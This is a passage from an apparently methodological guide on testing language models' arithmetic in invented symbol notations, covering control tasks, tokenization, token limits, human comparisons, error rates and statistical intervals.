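| Copying | hray → hray | Whether the model can reproduce the symbols |
| Translating into digits | hray → 4827 | Whether it can read them with the key |
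| Translating into symbols | 8023 → ruai | Whether it can write an answer in them |
| Sum without carries | hdai + ivda = yeiv | Whether it can add single columns |
| Spaced symbols | h r a y + i d c e | Whether the tokenizer is causing the errors |

The copying and translation tasks should use strings of the same length as the operands and answers in the test. Translation has to be tested in both directions, since a model may read a symbol more reliably than it writes it.

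**Sums without carries.** If a model can solve sums like 4123 + 3512 = 7635 written in the new symbols, but fails on sums of the same length with carries, the symbols alone can't explain the failure. Only about 4% of random five-digit sums have no carry, so a program has to construct them. They also use smaller digits on average, and their answers never have an extra digit, so the sums with carries should have answers of the same length. With ordinary digits, Bolton and colleagues found that small Qwen3.5 models became steadily less accurate at multiplication as the amount of carrying grew, except at the largest size, which had too few problems without carries to judge.

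**Spaced symbols.** Spaces usually give each letter its own token, but a tokenizer may treat a letter with a space before it as different from the same letter without one. In "h r a y", the first letter may lack the space that the others have. Such differences can mislead models. When Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, asked ten open models to replace marked words, the models sometimes wrote the same word again in different tokens. Putting a space before every symbol, including those in the key, avoids the problem.

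If the letters in a test are separated by spaces, the digit version needs the same spaces, because separators can lower accuracy by themselves. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of each operand, the final Olmo 3 model's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.3%, though on a different sample of sums. If only the letters were spaced, a loss caused by the spaces would be wrongly attributed to the letters.

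The letter and digit prompts should be the same length. If the letter prompt contains a key, a list of sums and two worked examples, the digit prompt should contain the same material in digits. Testers should also inspect the exact text that reaches the model. Golikov and colleagues found that reversing a question's characters could accidentally create a code for "backspace", which deletes a character. They removed such sequences before the test.

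A test needs an output limit high enough for the model to finish its answer. Srivastava and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered reasoning models' accuracy from 72% to 44%. New notation takes more words to work through, so a limit that is high enough for problems in digits may cut off many replies to problems in letters. Testers can raise the limit until the score stops changing. Nwadike and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy at several limits, which also shows whether a model uses more steps on harder problems. But a model may fail to stop at any limit, as the final Olmo 3 model sometimes did, which is a separate kind of failure.

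### Comparing models with people

People also slow down and make mistakes in new notation. A fair comparison with a model has to state how much practice the people and the model each had, and whether the people could use paper.

In experiments with new symbols, people usually practise first. *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers* describes blocks of 60 trials in which participants matched six new symbols to digits. A sound after each response gave them feedback, and they continued until they reached a required accuracy. A model typically gets a key and perhaps two worked examples, but the key remains available throughout the test, and the model's training text includes far more about arithmetic than any person has read.

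Human results can also leave out the people who struggled. In *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, one group of 18 students learned symbols for the numbers 1 to 9. The researchers excluded two students whose error rate was above 5% after the fifth practice block, and two more whose error rate was above 5% in the main task of comparing numbers. At an error rate of exactly 5% per symbol, a person would get only about 44% of five-digit sums right, because each sum involves reading and writing 16 symbols.

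The task can affect test results as much as the symbols do. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*, a review from October 2025, describes people who learned the rules of an invented number system and then compared numbers in it with more than 95% accuracy, but computer science students had systematic difficulties converting numbers between bases and calculating in them. The review suggests that this is because converting and adding are harder than comparing, and because the students worked with familiar digits, whose usual meaning can interfere. Some language models show a similar interference when a familiar symbol takes on a new meaning.

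*The Role of Number Notation* comes closer to a test of addition. Adults saw a sum such as 19 + 42, written in an invented base-4 notation, and judged whether a proposed answer was correct. Wrong answers could differ from the right one in the ones, fours or sixteens place. Since the participants only had to check an answer, their accuracy isn't a fair standard for a model that has to write one.

Practice can also change how people solve problems. In an exercise from *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders*, participants solved problems such as A + 2 = C. Twenty sheets repeated the same letters, so participants could come to recall the answers instead of counting. Two more sheets used different letters to test whether the skill carried over. A practised person may therefore rely on recall as much as a model does, and testing either requires new problems.

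None of these experiments had people write the answers to five-digit sums in new symbols, so they provide no human score to compare with a model's. Golikov and colleagues call their own text changes trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rule. This is plausible, but their design assumes it. To measure a human score, researchers could give people the model's prompt on paper. One group could write out their working and another only the answer, matching the two answer modes. The researchers should report how long people took and anyone they excluded.

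### How low a score needs explaining

Suppose a model gets 98% of five-digit sums right in digits. In the copying and translating controls, it handles each new symbol correctly 97% of the time. A sum with a six-digit answer has 16 symbols to read and write, five in each operand and six in the answer. If the errors are independent, the expected accuracy in the new notation is

0.98 × 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.60.

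If a model misreads or miswrites 3% of the symbols, that is enough to explain a drop of 38 points to a score near 60%. A score of 10% needs a further explanation, because symbol errors alone would produce it only if the model got about 13% of the symbols wrong.

The prediction depends on how precisely the 97% rate was measured. If it comes from 200 symbols, the true rate could plausibly lie between 93.6% and 98.6%, and the expected accuracy between about 34% and 78%. With 2,000 symbols, the range for expected accuracy narrows to about 52% to 67%. Errors may also cluster in certain problems, which would make the expected accuracy higher. Testers can check this by counting how often the model translates all the numbers in a problem correctly, instead of multiplying the rates for single symbols.

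#### Sample size

The test score has its own margin of error. Hou and colleagues and Dalton both use the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for scores near 0% or 100%. For a share p of n correct answers, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With 100 problems, a score of 60% has an interval of about 50% to 69%, and a score of 10% has an interval of about 6% to 17%. The second interval lies far below the prediction, so 100 problems are enough to tell these two cases apart, but too few for finer distinctions. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 separate problems in each condition. Even a score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of almost 4%.

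Answers in the same reply tend to be right or wrong together, so Hou and colleagues, who put ten sums in each prompt, widened their intervals. If a test has n sums in total, with m in each prompt, and outcomes within a prompt have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is n divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten sums per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, 100 sums provide only as much information as about 36 sums asked separately.

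A test is more sensitive when both conditions use the same problems. With written reasoning, Dalton's final model solved 32 problems that it had failed when it gave only the answer, and failed 14 that it had solved that way. If written reasoning made no difference, these 46 changes should split about evenly. By the McNemar test, the chance of a split at least this uneven would then be about 1%, which Dalton adjusted to 3% because the study made three such comparisons.

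### Classifying errors and reporting results

Testers should first separate wrong sums from replies that contain no sum, as *Semantic Deception* did. Such replies include refusals, which Golikov and colleagues got from Claude Opus 4.6, and replies cut off by the token limit, which those researchers counted as failures. Grading programs also make mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues' program could extract an answer from 98.7% of replies, but the remaining 1.3% would matter for a model that is right 98% of the time.

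When a reply includes written working, the first wrong step is the most informative, because later errors may follow from it. Suppose a model reads idce as 3169 instead of 3196 and adds 4827 + 3169 = 7996. Its answer in letters is ycce instead of ruai. Every letter is wrong, although the model added correctly and only swapped two digits. When the reply contains only an answer, a program can calculate the result of each likely misreading and check whether any of them matches the model's answer.

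Researchers with access to the training text can also look for recall in individual steps. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that OLMo 2 gave to possible next tokens with how often each token followed the same words in the training text. By this measure, memorised continuations of the preceding words were the main influence on up to 67% of wrong tokens. Because the measure is a correlation, it can suggest recall but doesn't prove it.

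A report should name the exact model, the test date, the answer mode, the reasoning effort, the token limit, the prompts and the grading rules. It should give one score that counts missing answers as failures and another that leaves them out. Dalton's results show how far the two can differ.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A model might misread some symbols and also guess some carries. The table therefore pairs each explanation with the pattern it predicts and with a control result that would count against it as the main cause:

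| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Control result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | High accuracy on published problems and small sums, lower accuracy on new ones, and wrong answers that repeat an old answer | Equal accuracy on fresh problems with the same length and carries |
| Heuristics | Errors concentrated in certain sums, such as those where the next column sums to 9 | No extra errors on varied sums built to defeat the suspected heuristic |
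| Tokenization | Accuracy that changes with digit grouping, for example in a cycle of three | The same gap when spaces give every symbol its own token in both notations |
| Unread notation | Failures in copying or translating, and low scores even on sums without carries | Accurate translation of whole problems in both directions, with sums still failing |
| Accumulated noise | Accuracy that falls smoothly with length, and errors that vary between attempts | The same sums failing on every attempt, or a sudden drop just beyond a known training length |
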